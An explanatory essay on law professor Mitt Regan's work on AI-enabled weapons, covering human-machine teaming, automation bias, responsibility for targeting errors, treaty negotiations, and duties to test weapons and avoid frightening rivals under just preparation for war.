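# Mitt Regan on military AI: human-machine teaming, just preparation for war and legal risk

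## Mitt Regan's career and the basic terms of the military AI debate

Mitt (Milton C.) Regan is McDevitt Professor of Jurisprudence at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington. He writes on the law and ethics of military artificial intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and military officers in this field debate how much people may rely on machines to find and strike targets.

He came to the subject from legal ethics. According to Georgetown Law's newest biography of him, he clerked for Ruth Bader Ginsburg when she sat on the federal appeals court in Washington and for Justice William J. Brennan Jr. at the Supreme Court, and practised at Davis Polk & Wardwell. Two of his books are about professional failure: *Eat What You Kill* (2004) follows the fall of a Wall Street lawyer, and *Confidence Games* (2014, with Tanina Rostain) examines the lawyers and accountants of the tax shelter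 industry. *BigLaw* (2021, with Lisa Rohrer) is about money and meaning in large law firms. His later work deals with targeted killing, covert action and hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts that a state keeps below the level of open war. He brings his earlier interest in professional failure to his work on weapons. Military strikes are carried out by large organisations, and Regan looks for the risks more in how their many people and machines depend on one another than in the choice of whoever fires.

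In *Drone Strike* (2022), Regan examined how two decades of US strikes outside war zones had affected al-Qaeda and civilians, drawing on more than 60 empirical studies and al-Qaeda's own letters. He explains in the Lieber Institute's *Drone Strikes, Military Advantage, and Armed Conflict* (2022) that the strikes had no discernible effect on the group's growth or its total number of attacks, but that those on its core leadership in Pakistan helped to reduce the threat to the United States. Estimates cited in his *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing* (2023) suggest that civilians made up more than 20% of the dead from 2002 to 2012 and between 3.5% and 4.4% from 2013 to 2021.

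Regan's biographies do not agree on his posts in military AI, so it matters when each one appeared.

- He belongs to a project on ethical risk management for AI-enabled weapons at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which runs from January 2025 to June 2028. Georgetown Law calls this membership current in a biography that also lists a 2026 casebook.
- He sits on a group at the Institute for Defense Analyses that advises DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on AI ethics, and he advises the NATO Innovation Fund on the same subject. Just Security, an online law journal, lists both roles on a page from October 2025 or later. Georgetown Law's newest biography has neither, so they may have ended since.
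- He has been a Senior Fellow of the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership at the US Naval Academy, and held that title by July 2022. PRIO still gives it in an undated biography. Georgetown Law and Just Security have both left it out, and it is the least certain of his current posts.

These roles bring him close to the people who build and pay for military AI. They also fit his premise that states may develop such weapons and that the useful argument is about how they do so.

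### From a drone's camera to a strike

The targeting process is the steps by which a military gathers intelligence, chooses a target, approves an attack, carries it out and assesses the result. An invented example shows where AI can be used. A surveillance drone films a truck on a road behind the front line. Object-recognition software labels the shape "truck" and attaches a confidence score. A second program compares the truck's route with intercepted radio traffic and adds it to a list of suspected ammunition carriers. An analyst reviews the list, and a decision-support tool proposes a weapon and a time. An officer with the authority to order strikes reads the recommendation and approves it. The missile may then use image recognition to follow the truck in the last seconds. Afterwards, analysts study the footage to see what the missile hit.

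The officer in this story makes the final decision using a marked image, a label and a score, and she may never have looked at the original video. Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that earlier exchanges with machines can powerfully shape a person's understanding of the situation, even when that person makes the final decision. If the truck was carrying flour and the second program misread its route, the mistake affects each later step until somebody checks the original evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, makes that check less likely.

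This is why the two authors define an AI-enabled weapon as one that uses AI and machine learning in the targeting process, for tasks such as recognising objects, identifying targets or supporting a decision. The missile in the example could be decades old and contain no AI, and the system would still qualify because of the software that found the truck. They exclude a tank that merely drives itself, since it raises very different issues. This broad definition is useful because it covers the early stages where errors enter unnoticed. But counting analysis software as part of a weapon makes it hard to separate the weapon from ordinary intelligence work, a distinction a regulator would need.

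The better-known term "autonomous weapon system" is narrower in one respect. *The Ethics of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, gives the US Department of Defense's definition of the term as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The truck strike does not meet this definition because an officer had to approve it. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by fixed rules could meet it without using machine learning. Most of Regan's argument concerns AI-enabled weapons rather than the autonomous weapons discussed in much of the public argument about "killer robots".

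Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and AI systems so that each shapes what the other does. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) uses the phrase for, among other things, pairing human operators with semi-autonomous machines, and warns that armed forces that neglect it may lose their advantage to rivals. Regan and Davidovic are less concerned with that advantage. They describe machines that augment human judgment without replacing it, and they want states to consider carefully which tasks to assign to people and which to machines.

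A weapon system with a person "in the loop" cannot attack until that person approves, while one with a person "on the loop" goes ahead by itself under the supervision of someone who can stop it. If the truck strike had worked the second way, the officer would have seen a notice that the system was about to fire and had a few seconds to cancel, and her silence would have counted as consent. Regan explains both arrangements in a November 2024 interview, TalksOnLaw's *Autonomous Deadly Weapons*, and also discusses two harder cases. Aegis, a naval defence system that militaries have accepted for decades, fires automatically at incoming missiles. Some Ukrainian and Russian loitering drones, which circle an area before diving at a target, can complete a strike after losing their link to the operator, with nobody in or on the loop.

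The PRIO project studies this whole chain. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher and Regan's most frequent co-author on AI, leads it with Greg Reichberg of PRIO, and the Research Council of Norway funds it. According to PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, the team assumes that finding and reducing ethical risks requires looking at the entire targeting process and the full life of every AI tool used in it. Georgetown Law's Center on National Security, a partner in the work, divides that life into two systems. One ends when a military receives a weapon it can use ethically in the conditions it expects, and the other ends when somebody uses the weapon. People and AI share tasks in both. A fault in the truck software could therefore have arisen during its training, years before the drone took off, or on the afternoon of the strike.

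The project has until mid-2028 to produce a map of the weapon's life cycle, clearer terms, a survey of how the defence industry and armed forces now govern AI, guidance for policymakers, and risk assessment tools for contractors, procurement teams, investors and users. Its value will depend a good deal on whether procurement offices adopt the tools.

### Three rules for the officer

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules bear directly on the officer's decision. *Autonomous Weapons*, the handout that accompanies Regan's interview, briefly defines all three.

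Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target combatants but not civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the hostilities. The rule also distinguishes military from civilian objects. A truck carrying shells to the front is a lawful target, but one carrying flour to a bakery is not, though the two may look identical from the air. Whether a truck may be attacked depends on its load, its destination and the people on board, which software usually has to infer from indirect signs.

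An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate, which means the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. If the ammunition truck has stopped beside a crowded market, the officer has to weigh the likely deaths among the shoppers against the value of destroying the shells, and the law supplies no formula for doing so.

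Regan's work on drones shows how uncertain the military advantage of a strike can be. In the Lieber Institute essay, he argues that killing a commander plausibly weakens a conventional army because decisions and resources flow down from the top. Al-Qaeda is a network of local groups that raise their own money and choose their own attacks, so losing a leader may not affect the organisation as a whole. He infers that some strikes on it yield no military advantage and so fail the tests of necessity and proportionality. By this argument, targeting software could identify a man correctly and with high confidence, yet killing him could still yield no military advantage.

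The rule also applies to each attack separately. A hundred strikes on trucks might each be proportionate yet together leave a town without food deliveries. Regan is part of a separate project on this problem, under way since 2023. In it, Georgetown Law's Center on National Security argues that international law does not adequately require decision-makers to consider how harm to civilians accumulates.

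The rule of precautions requires an attacker to take all feasible measures to limit harm to civilians and civilian infrastructure. The officer might have someone check the raw video, wait for the truck to leave the market, or choose a smaller warhead. What is feasible depends heavily on time. If an AI system delivers its recommendation an hour earlier, she has more time for these steps, unless a commander uses the saved hour to approve more strikes.

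### Going to war and fighting it

All three rules belong to *jus in bello*, the principles for how a war may justly be fought. *Jus ad bellum* covers when a state may justly resort to war. Lawyers use both Latin terms for legal rules, while philosophers use them for moral principles in the just war tradition. Regan's essay for the Lieber Institute is mainly legal, and his article with Davidovic is mainly moral.

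The two bodies of principle are independent. Regan notes that states must obey the rules on fighting whether or not they had the right to go to war. A soldier in an aggressor's army can lawfully destroy an ammunition truck, and a soldier defending her own country breaks those rules if she deliberately attacks a bakery's truck.

The case is harder if the truck belongs to a militant group in another country where there is no armed conflict. A state that wants to strike it needs a justification for using force there, usually self-defence, and needs to know which rules govern the strike. Regan reports that, on the most common international view, the law of war applies only within an armed conflict, and human rights law, which limits killing much more tightly, applies everywhere else. The United States has avoided the question by treating its whole campaign against al-Qaeda as one armed conflict.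 Regan suggests that it might do better to treat strikes as separate acts of self-defence, but he concedes that every available answer to which rules would then apply has practical difficulties.

AI-enabled weapons can cause problems under both headings. Software that mistakes the flour truck for an ammunition carrier endangers civilians during a war, and a system that misreads a patrol boat during a tense week between two states could help start one. Regan and Davidovic take both dangers as reasons to judge states on what they do before a war, under *jus ante bellum*, the principles of just preparation for war.

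### The texts and their authors

Regan is the sole author of *Drone Strike* and the essays drawn from it, but he wrote most of his work on AI with others. For the 2023 article on just preparation, he led the section on the security dilemma, in which one state's arms make others feel less secure, so they arm in turn. Davidovic, then at the University of Iowa, led the section on testing and evaluation, so the claims about testing are primarily hers, though each edited the other's part.

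Davidovic and Regan published two further versions. *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023) is a report for a policy audience. The Stockdale Center published it with BABL AI, a company where Davidovic was chief ethics officer. *Jus Ante Bellum and AI-Enabled Weapons* (2025) restates the case as a book chapter. All three texts present the same line of argument, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

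Regan is one of the 17 people named as authors on *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on deliberate attacks against machine learning systems that grew out of a July 2022 workshop. The authors state that they hold a wide range of views and do not necessarily endorse each recommendation, so readers cannot safely treat any given line as Regan's opinion.

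The interview needs similar care because TalksOnLaw prepared the summary and handout, which mostly paraphrase Regan, and later added a news update on events up to the autumn of 2026, about two years after he spoke. Davidovic also publishes on her own within the PRIO project. According to PRIO, she criticises most policy proposals in an article for *Nature Machine Intelligence* because they rely on vague calls for "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much human judgment the use of force requires. Regan works on the same problem but did not co-write the article.

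## Human-machine teams and responsibility for targeting decisions

Regan thinks that having a person approve or stop the strike at the end of the targeting process, the usual proposal for keeping AI-enabled weapons under control, is a weaker safeguard than it looks. He explains why in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an essay he wrote alone. Two months earlier he had given a keynote on AI weapons and "systems thinking" at *Artificial Intelligence and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a symposium of the Iowa law journal Transnational Law & Contemporary Problems. The essay and the 2024 interview are better evidence of his own view of responsibility than the papers he wrote with Davidovic.

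### Control before the last step

Regan begins with the fact that militaries already use machine learning to find targets and to help estimate the effects of striking them. As the truck example showed, such software shapes the officer's view of the case before she decides anything. She can reject its recommendation, but she cannot easily see what it leaves out. The handout *Autonomous Weapons* reports Regan's caution that having a person at the last step does not guarantee meaningful oversight of the earlier steps. In the TalksOnLaw interview, he says that "the notion of human control is a property of the system as a whole".

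In his essay, Regan calls a human-machine team a sociotechnical system, a term from systems theory for people, technology and institutions that work together towards a goal. The parts affect one another, so a change in one can cause trouble in another. For instance, faster software may lead a commander to demand more strikes, which leaves analysts less time to check each one.

When the Aegis naval defence system is in automatic mode, for example, nobody approves each shot, but people decide when to switch that mode on and define in advance what it may treat as a threat. This is easier because very few harmless objects resemble a missile flying fast towards a warship over open sea.

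The same reasoning is less reassuring for the loitering drones that finish a strike after losing their link. Suppose the operator chooses an area and a type of target, the link fails, and a family then drives into the area. The operator's earlier choice is the only human judgment in the strike, and it is out of date. Investigators can use Regan's principle to decide where to look for human control, but it doesn't set a minimum, and a military could cite it to defend a weapon even if humans have very little control over it across the whole system.

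In his most detailed example, a person did approve the attack. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was also in a firefight with Iranian speedboats. Its equipment correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but key crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military signal, and the captain authorised two missiles.

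The official investigation blamed human error under stress. Regan points to an earlier cause, the design of the software. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare readings and calculate the difference in their heads or by hand. A systems engineer had suggested showing the rate, but the designers did not adopt the idea.

TalksOnLaw introduces the interview with a case that ended better. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the alert up the chain. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. A general rule of trusting people over machines would have helped here but not on the Vincennes, where the crew misread a computer that was right. Petrov also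 had a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer, whereas an analyst who gets all their information from software may have no such reason.

### Automation bias

Automation bias makes operators even less likely to form their own doubts about a recommendation. Checking a recommendation takes time, and an operator who has seen the software succeed a hundred times has little reason to check the next one. She also risks criticism if she overrules a recommendation that turns out to have been right.

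Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured how far people defer to AI advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments with a total of 558 participants, each person watched a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to identify it as an enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and the participant could change their answer. Although the advice was random, participants reversed their decisions in most cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

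The participants were students and online volunteers with no military training, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also had to rely on a fleeting memory, which makes deference more reasonable than it would be for an analyst who can replay a video. The experiments therefore cannot show how often trained officers defer, but they support the possibility Regan's argument depends on, because they show that a person who holds the final decision can still make it worse by following a machine's advice.

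Working conditions can strengthen the tendency. In the essay, Regan discusses Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where algorithms list people and buildings as potential targets and humans decide whether to strike them. He reports that some observers argue that orders to hit as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible, left people less able to weigh other information. The risk also depends on earlier choices that the operator approving a name may not know about, such as which features mark a man as a Hamas militant and how certain a match must be before the software lists him.

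To address these problems, Regan wants designers to consult commanders, operators and people whom the system may affect. He also wants militaries to keep adjusting a system after they field it, because operators may start using it for tasks it was never meant for. He thinks demands for "explainable" AI are too general, because a software engineer needs to know how the model works, a commander needs to know when to deploy it, and an operator at the front needs different information. These measures could help people catch errors, but they would do little for an officer with twenty seconds per target. Human Rights Watch addresses this lack of time more directly in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), where it asks that the speed and scale of military systems stay within human cognitive capacities.

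### Who can fairly be blamed

If control belongs to a whole system, it is hard to say who answers for a wrongful death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007, and Schieman summarises his argument. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The engineers could not foresee everything the machine would do and may have warned of its limits. The commander who sent it into combat could not predict its choice either, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Just war principles require that someone answer for unjustified killing, so Sparrow concludes that no autonomous weapon can satisfy them. Later writers call this problem the responsibility gap.

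Responsibility can be hard to assign even when software only supports the decision and an officer approves each strike. If she had a few seconds to decide, a high confidence score and no access to the original video, it seems unfair to blame her alone. The people who trained the software, tested it and set the pace of operations may each have made a small misjudgment that none of them would think of as killing someone.

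Regan responds that accountability need not rest on one person. He draws on a group of scholars who divide control into technical, sociotechnical and governance levels and argue that people must exercise it at every level before, during and after deployment. Accountability can then be spread across many kinds of human involvement, none of which can guarantee control of the whole by itself.

The main question is whether this leaves anyone who can fairly be blamed. People are usually blameworthy for a harm when they had reason to foresee it and could have acted differently. By that standard, Regan's approach identifies fault in the Vincennes case that the official investigation passed over. Whoever rejected the altitude display had an engineer's suggestion and could have followed it. That may justify blame for a poor design decision, but hardly for 290 deaths. The crew misread their instruments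 in a fight, and the captain trusted the crew. Even taken together, these individual faults seem smaller than the wrong done. The navy court-martialled nobody, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

Militaries could narrow this difference by giving people specific duties in advance. One named official might sign for the training data, another for the confidence threshold, and a commander for the number of strikes each analyst reviews in an hour. A failure in any of these duties would then be a breach by an identifiable person. Regan points towards such a scheme but does not say who should hold which duty or what penalty should follow a breach. Without those details, spreading accountability makes it easy for everyone to blame someone else.

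Seumas Miller, a philosopher who edited *National Security Intelligence and Ethics* (2022) with Regan and Patrick Walsh, has a theory that addresses part of this problem. He treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, in which people who act together towards a shared aim are each responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the result. On this view, the analyst, the programmer and the officer who set out to destroy ammunition trucks are jointly responsible for a baker's death, provided they were at fault, rather than each carrying a small fraction of the blame. The theory works less well for a contractor who trained a general image-recognition model years earlier for a civilian customer, since he did not share the officer's aim.

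*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department centre for Asia-Pacific security studies, argues that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because long-range artillery and strategic bombing had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. It holds that responsibility stays with human commanders, who must not use a machine's output as an excuse. This position is clear, and armed forces already hold commanders to account for much that they do not do themselves. However, the comparison with artillery is incomplete, because AI systems can also recommend targets.

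Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that agency emerges from the interaction of people and machines, and that one cannot understand it by studying them separately. If she is right, some mistakes will be attributable to neither the officer nor the software. This supports Regan's description of targeting but makes his account of blame harder to complete.

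TalksOnLaw's news update describes a 2026 attack at Minab, Iran, as the first widely reported case that people attributed partly to over-reliance on an AI targeting tool. The attack may eventually offer a better test than the 1988 strike, but the update identifies neither the tool nor any investigation behind the attribution, so the case cannot yet support a conclusion about AI or blame. Investigators would have to establish what the software recommended, who relied on it, and whether they had the time and information to check its recommendation.

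### Whether machines should select people at all

Holding someone responsible would not satisfy some critics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of IHL, holds that autonomous systems should never select human targets. An ICRC (2018) blog post noted that militaries had generally limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects such as incoming projectiles, vehicles and ships, in highly constrained settings, and suggested that the ethical boundary might lie there.

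There are good reasons not to let weapons select people as targets on their own. Attacking a soldier becomes unlawful the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor may not detect the change. Another objection concerns dignity. If a machine selects him by matching a pattern, no human has considered whether this particular man should die. Regan's system-wide control is weakest here, because designers and commanders can decide months ahead which kinds of people a weapon may attack, but they cannot consider a man they have never seen. The acceptance of Aegis does not answer these objections, since Aegis targets missiles.

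In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, defends autonomous weapons by arguing that their critics idealize human soldiers. He says critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels compassion, but real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and some take revenge. If a machine obeyed the law more reliably than they do, he argues, keeping humans in charge would lead to more civilian deaths, and critics would have to say how many of those deaths they would accept to preserve human judgment.

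Heller compares humans with machines, but critics replied in 2025 that the two rarely work separately. In actual and planned military use, AI shapes what people see and people shape what the AI does, so errors come from the two together. The critics add that the rules of responsibility for war crimes should take account of such errors. This is close to Regan's view, and it weakens Heller's case against decision support more than his case for a fully autonomous weapon, where a direct comparison with soldiers still makes sense.

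In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if Heller's premise holds and the machines follow the rules of hostilities better than humans. They open with Dostoevsky's remark that what man wants is independent choice. Petrov's decision shows the appeal of this idea, since he was valuable that night because he refused to do what the warning seemed to require. But independent choice also includes the freedom to commit atrocities, so anyone who values it has to show that people use it for mercy often enough to outweigh the harm.

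### What the human is there to do

In these disputes, the human in the loop has several different jobs. Davidovic has also made this point in work she wrote alone. Her 2022 essay, *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, questioned the enthusiasm for the idea. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) argues that people can exert control over AI in various ways and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of those ways. According to PRIO, the taxonomy distinguishes the purposes of human involvement, its types and its targets, meaning what a policy governs.

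The truck example shows why the purpose of human control matters. If the officer is there to catch mistakes, she needs the raw video, enough time and perhaps a second analyst who has not seen the software's label. If she is there so that someone is accountable for the strike, she needs authority and a reasonable understanding of the system's limits. If the aim is to respect the driver's dignity, she has to think about him in particular, and a careful software test the year before cannot replace that. A policy that requires "human control" without stating its purpose could achieve one of these aims and fail at the other two.

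The taxonomy gives no rule for which purpose should take priority when they conflict, but a government using it would at least have to state its choice. Davidovic returned to the subject in *Without a Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article on reducing the ethical risks of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons when no human is in the loop.

### Human control in the treaty talks

International negotiations have concentrated on the last step of targeting. Their main forum is a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, the group dates to 2016 and its mandate was to seek consensus by 2026 on a draft for a possible legal instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles,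 including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems. Because the talks run by consensus, any major military power can block a binding text.

Regan complains that this forum ignores the use of AI he considers most pressing. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 on military AI, which refers to the whole life cycle of AI capabilities, from pre-design to decommissioning, as Regan wants. But the Assembly asked states for views on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, and the replies were not used in later consultations on those weapons. Regan doubts that states will widen the CCW group's remit and suggests that they use the General Assembly process to exchange good practice on decision support.

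US policy has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. According to TalksOnLaw, the Pentagon has been revising the directive since a presidential memorandum of June 2026.

Campaigners want states to go further than sharing good practice. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules and safeguards. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, wants rules that stop AI from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and that make its use traceable. Both groups share much of Regan's diagnosis, including the danger of software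 that only makes recommendations, but they disagree with him about what should happen in the meantime. Regan would let militaries keep using these systems while improving them. His own account of Gaza makes that position harder to defend, because he names no pace of strikes or level of error at which a military should stop.

Diplomacy on autonomous weapons themselves has sped up. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57 in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, and the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC renewed their call for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In September 2026, TalksOnLaw reports, the CCW group reached consensus on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 was then to decide whether to open formal negotiations. Before the conference, Blanchard explained in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that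 if states did not continue the existing effort, they would need new procedures within the UN or an agreement outside it. A treaty that kept to the group's subject would cover weapons that strike without human intervention, but not the software that put the truck on a target list.

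## Just preparation for war: testing AI-enabled weapons and avoiding an arms race

Even with a treaty on autonomous weapons, states would decide for themselves how carefully to build and test other AI-enabled weapons. Regan and Davidovic hold that states already have moral duties here, and that these begin years before any war. Their argument in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* belongs to *jus ante bellum*, a young branch of just war theory. The philosopher Harry van der Linden had proposed that a state should prepare for war in ways that make it less likely to resort to force unjustly or to fight unjustly. For AI-enabled weapons, the argument runs roughly as follows:

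1. A state may arm itself to protect people from violent attacks on their fundamental rights.
2. How it arms affects the chance that it will later start an unjust war or fight a war unjustly, so it must arm in ways that keep that chance low.
3. AI-enabled weapons raise the chance of both, because they are brittle (they work badly outside the conditions their makers trained them for) and opaque (operators often cannot find out why a system produced a given output).
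4. Rigorous testing and legal review before fielding reduce this danger.
5. A state that frightens its rivals gives them a motive to field such weapons untested.

Regan and Davidovic conclude that a state must test and review AI-enabled weapons before fielding them, and must develop them in ways that alarm other states as little as possible. Davidovic led the work on testing, and Regan led the work on rivals' fears.

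The claim about rivals is the boldest. Van der Linden's principle concerns a country's own wars. Regan and his co-author extend it to weapons that other countries build out of fear, although people would normally blame those governments for their own haste. The extension makes sense if a rival's faulty system could pull both states into a war that neither chose. Regan and his co-author describe that danger but do not argue separately that the state that caused the fear is responsible for it.

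### Testing and trust

Engineers call the process testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Verification checks that a system meets the user's specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the user's purpose. Software that recognises 95% of trucks might pass verification but fail validation if the commander needs to know which trucks carry shells.

The authors want commanders and operators to have calibrated trust in a system, meaning that they rely on it exactly as much as its performance in a given setting warrants. They also borrow a distinction from Heather Roff and David Danks between two kinds of trust. Predictability-based trust is the kind people place in a good tool, which they expect to work tomorrow as it did today. Values-based trust is confidence that someone will act ethically in an unforeseen situation, based on knowing what that person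 believes and cares about. An advanced weapon that adapts to its surroundings calls for more values-based trust than a simple one, but the more it adapts, the harder it is for the people working with it to predict what it will prioritize.

The paper's partial remedy is to build ethical and legal requirements into the tests. That is sensible, but lawful behaviour in a thousand test scenes is still evidence of predictability. It is weak evidence of how the system would behave in an unfamiliar scene, where values-based trust matters.

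In their longer 2023 report, Davidovic and Regan say militaries should change their testing to establish a system's operating envelope, the conditions under which they can expect it to perform as intended. Testers should also keep testing while the weapon is in service, because armies move to new places and some models keep learning in use. A model that updates itself may eventually differ so much from the one the testers approved that it is in effect a new weapon.

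Nobody could repeat every test after every change, so the authors want testing to be modular, with clear rules about which changes require which tests. This is difficult because one recognition algorithm may help a tank steer and also help a commander find targets, and its output often feeds other algorithms. Testers therefore have to try the parts in combination, and with operators who have had different training.

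Simulations are often inadequate when the stakes are high, so the paper recommends collecting data in real conditions. One way to do this is shadow testing, in which the software runs in the field and records what it would have done but cannot act. The paper also recommends gradual fielding, using an analogy from a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses. A hospital lets junior doctors take on riskier work step by step, and an army could likewise certify a few of a system's functions while it keeps testing the others. Testers should also compare the system with a human or a simpler machine doing the same job, since software that works fairly well may still be the worse choice.

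### Moving the truck software to a desert

Davidovic and Regan note that an object-recognition model may work very well in one climate and poorly in another, for reasons nobody anticipated. Suppose the army in the truck example trained its software on footage of green farmland and now wants to use it in a desert. Under modular testing, its checklist might look like this:

| Check | Repeat it? | Reason |
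|---|---|---|
| Recognising trucks on video | Yes | Dust, glare and unfamiliar vehicles may cause new errors |
| Confidence scores | Yes | A score of 90% may no longer mean that nine labels in ten are right |
| Route-analysis program | Yes, using the model's desert output | Desert tracks differ from roads, and errors in the labels carry over |
| Analysts using the software | Yes | They need to know which mistakes to expect |
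| Missile warhead | Only if heat affects it | Its blast does not depend on the model |
| Legal review | Probably | The army is using the system in conditions its lawyers may not have considered |

The army could then run the software in shadow mode over the desert while analysts work from the raw video, and compare the two sets of results. If the software does badly, the army can leave the job to the analysts or retrain the model on desert footage. The retrained model would need more tests, including on farmland if the army still plans to use it there.

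Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that has joined the protocol to conduct a legal review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers have traditionally done this review after engineers finished testing. Davidovic and Regan favour doing the review and the testing together, so that the technical specification includes legal requirements and a change that triggers new tests may also trigger a new legal review.

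Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, takes a narrower view. He argues that a state must conduct a new review when the weapon changes materially or when the state's own obligations under international law change, and he rejects continuous review. Altering defensive cyber software so that it attacks enemy networks would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. By that standard, unchanged software used in a new climate might not need a new review.

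Buchan also explains that reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, which helps to close this gap. He imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for commanders. If the lawyers had approved the truck software for farmland only, using it in the desert would break a condition of its approval. This protection depends on how precisely the first reviewers recorded the approved operating conditions.

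### Why fear may lead rivals to skip tests

A state might test its AI-enabled weapons perfectly and still frighten other states into rushing theirs. This is the security dilemma, which can arise even if every state wants only to defend itself. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, the dilemma gets worse when states believe that attacking is easier than defending, and when they cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

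Regan and Davidovic expect AI to produce both conditions. Two drones may look identical while one has far better software, so satellite photographs show little of what a rival can do. Even a correct estimate may soon be out of date. States are also reluctant to reveal their software because it may be the source of their advantage, so they will find it hard to prove that a system is only for defence. Cautious governments will therefore assume the worst about their rivals' weapons.

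Speed adds to the fear. A state that expects an enemy to strike faster than its own officers can respond may want to strike first, or may build weapons that fire automatically on warning of an attack. In 1983, such a system would have left Stanislav Petrov no chance to question the warning he received. Speed also helps defenders, as when Aegis shoots down missiles. But the paper's argument requires only that governments *perceive* an advantage for the attacker, because they can act on that perception even when it is wrong.

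Their first remedy is restraint in language. A state needs to show that it can defend itself, but it should not boast of a decisive advantage, announce an "AI arms race" or describe wars run almost entirely by machines as inevitable. They then propose confidence-building measures, meaning steps that reduce suspicion between states:

- A state can publicly commit itself to testing and legal review. The authors call this a costly signal, because the tests take money and delay deployment, so rivals have some reason to believe it.
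- States can agree on definitions and exchange information about how they test, how they limit a system's area of operation and how they shut it down safely. They can do this without revealing the results for particular weapons.
- They can let outsiders watch a system operate without showing them its algorithms.
- They can set rules for encounters between autonomous systems, keep such systems out of sensitive places such as demilitarised zones, and agree not to use AI for crucial functions of nuclear weapons.

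Several of these ideas come from the Cold War. The proposed rules for encounters follow the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated the movements of American and Soviet warships. The authors doubt how far the comparison holds. Both superpowers had learned from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what they needed to avoid, whereas in 2023 states had no such shared experience of AI-enabled weapons. Inspectors could generally assess Cold War weapons by looking at them. Governments also built and controlled nuclear weapons themselves, while private companies develop much of today's AI. When an AI-enabled system causes harm, other states may be unable to tell whether the harm was accidental.

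They find some hope in the work of Kenneth Payne and Matthijs Maas, who point out that advanced military AI still requires rare expertise and, according to Maas, great computing power. The number of leading states that would have to agree may therefore be not much larger than it was for nuclear weapons. But they also cite Marie-France Desjardins's warning that confidence-building measures tend to be vague, to leave unclear how far states are obligated and to lack any means of verification.

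### Objections to the two duties

The philosopher Ned Dobos asks whether states may create and maintain the means to wage war at all. If they may not, rules for doing it well are irrelevant. In response, the authors side with Cécile Fabre, who defends standing armies as a way to protect people's fundamental rights. Their response is brief, and it supports having an army more directly than having AI-enabled weapons. They add that AI might reduce civilian casualties, and concede that a state need not match every weapon its adversaries develop.

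In the abstract of their 2025 book chapter, Davidovic and Regan instead set aside calls to prohibit or restrict AI-enabled weapons and ask what states must do if they continue to develop them. The two duties stay the same, and both include legal review as well as testing. The new framing makes the argument easier to accept, since someone who wants a ban can agree that, without one, states should at least test their weapons. But it doesn't answer the case for a ban.

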